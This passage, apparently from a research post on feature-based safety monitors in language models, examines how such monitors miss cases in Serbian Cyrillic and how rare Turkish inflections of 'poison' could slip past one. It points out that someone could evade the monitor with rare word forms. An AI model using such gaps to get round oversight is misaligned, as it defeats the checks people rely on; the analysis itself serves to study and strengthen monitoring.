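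Combining features might reduce the misses. If two features each missed 34.6% of cases, as in Serbian Cyrillic, and their failures were independent, both would miss only 12%. But the failures are probably related, because whatever weakens one feature on a Cyrillic sentence can weaken the others. Each extra feature also adds false alarms.

None of these experiments compares inflected forms within a language. A monitor for talk of poison in Turkish would have to fire on *zehir* ("poison"), *zehri* (the accusative, which drops a vowel), and *zehirlerden* ("from the poisons"). It could miss common forms because they have their own absorbing features, and rare forms because the model does not combine their tokens properly. A test on ordinary text would contain few of the rare forms, but someone trying to avoid the monitor could use them.
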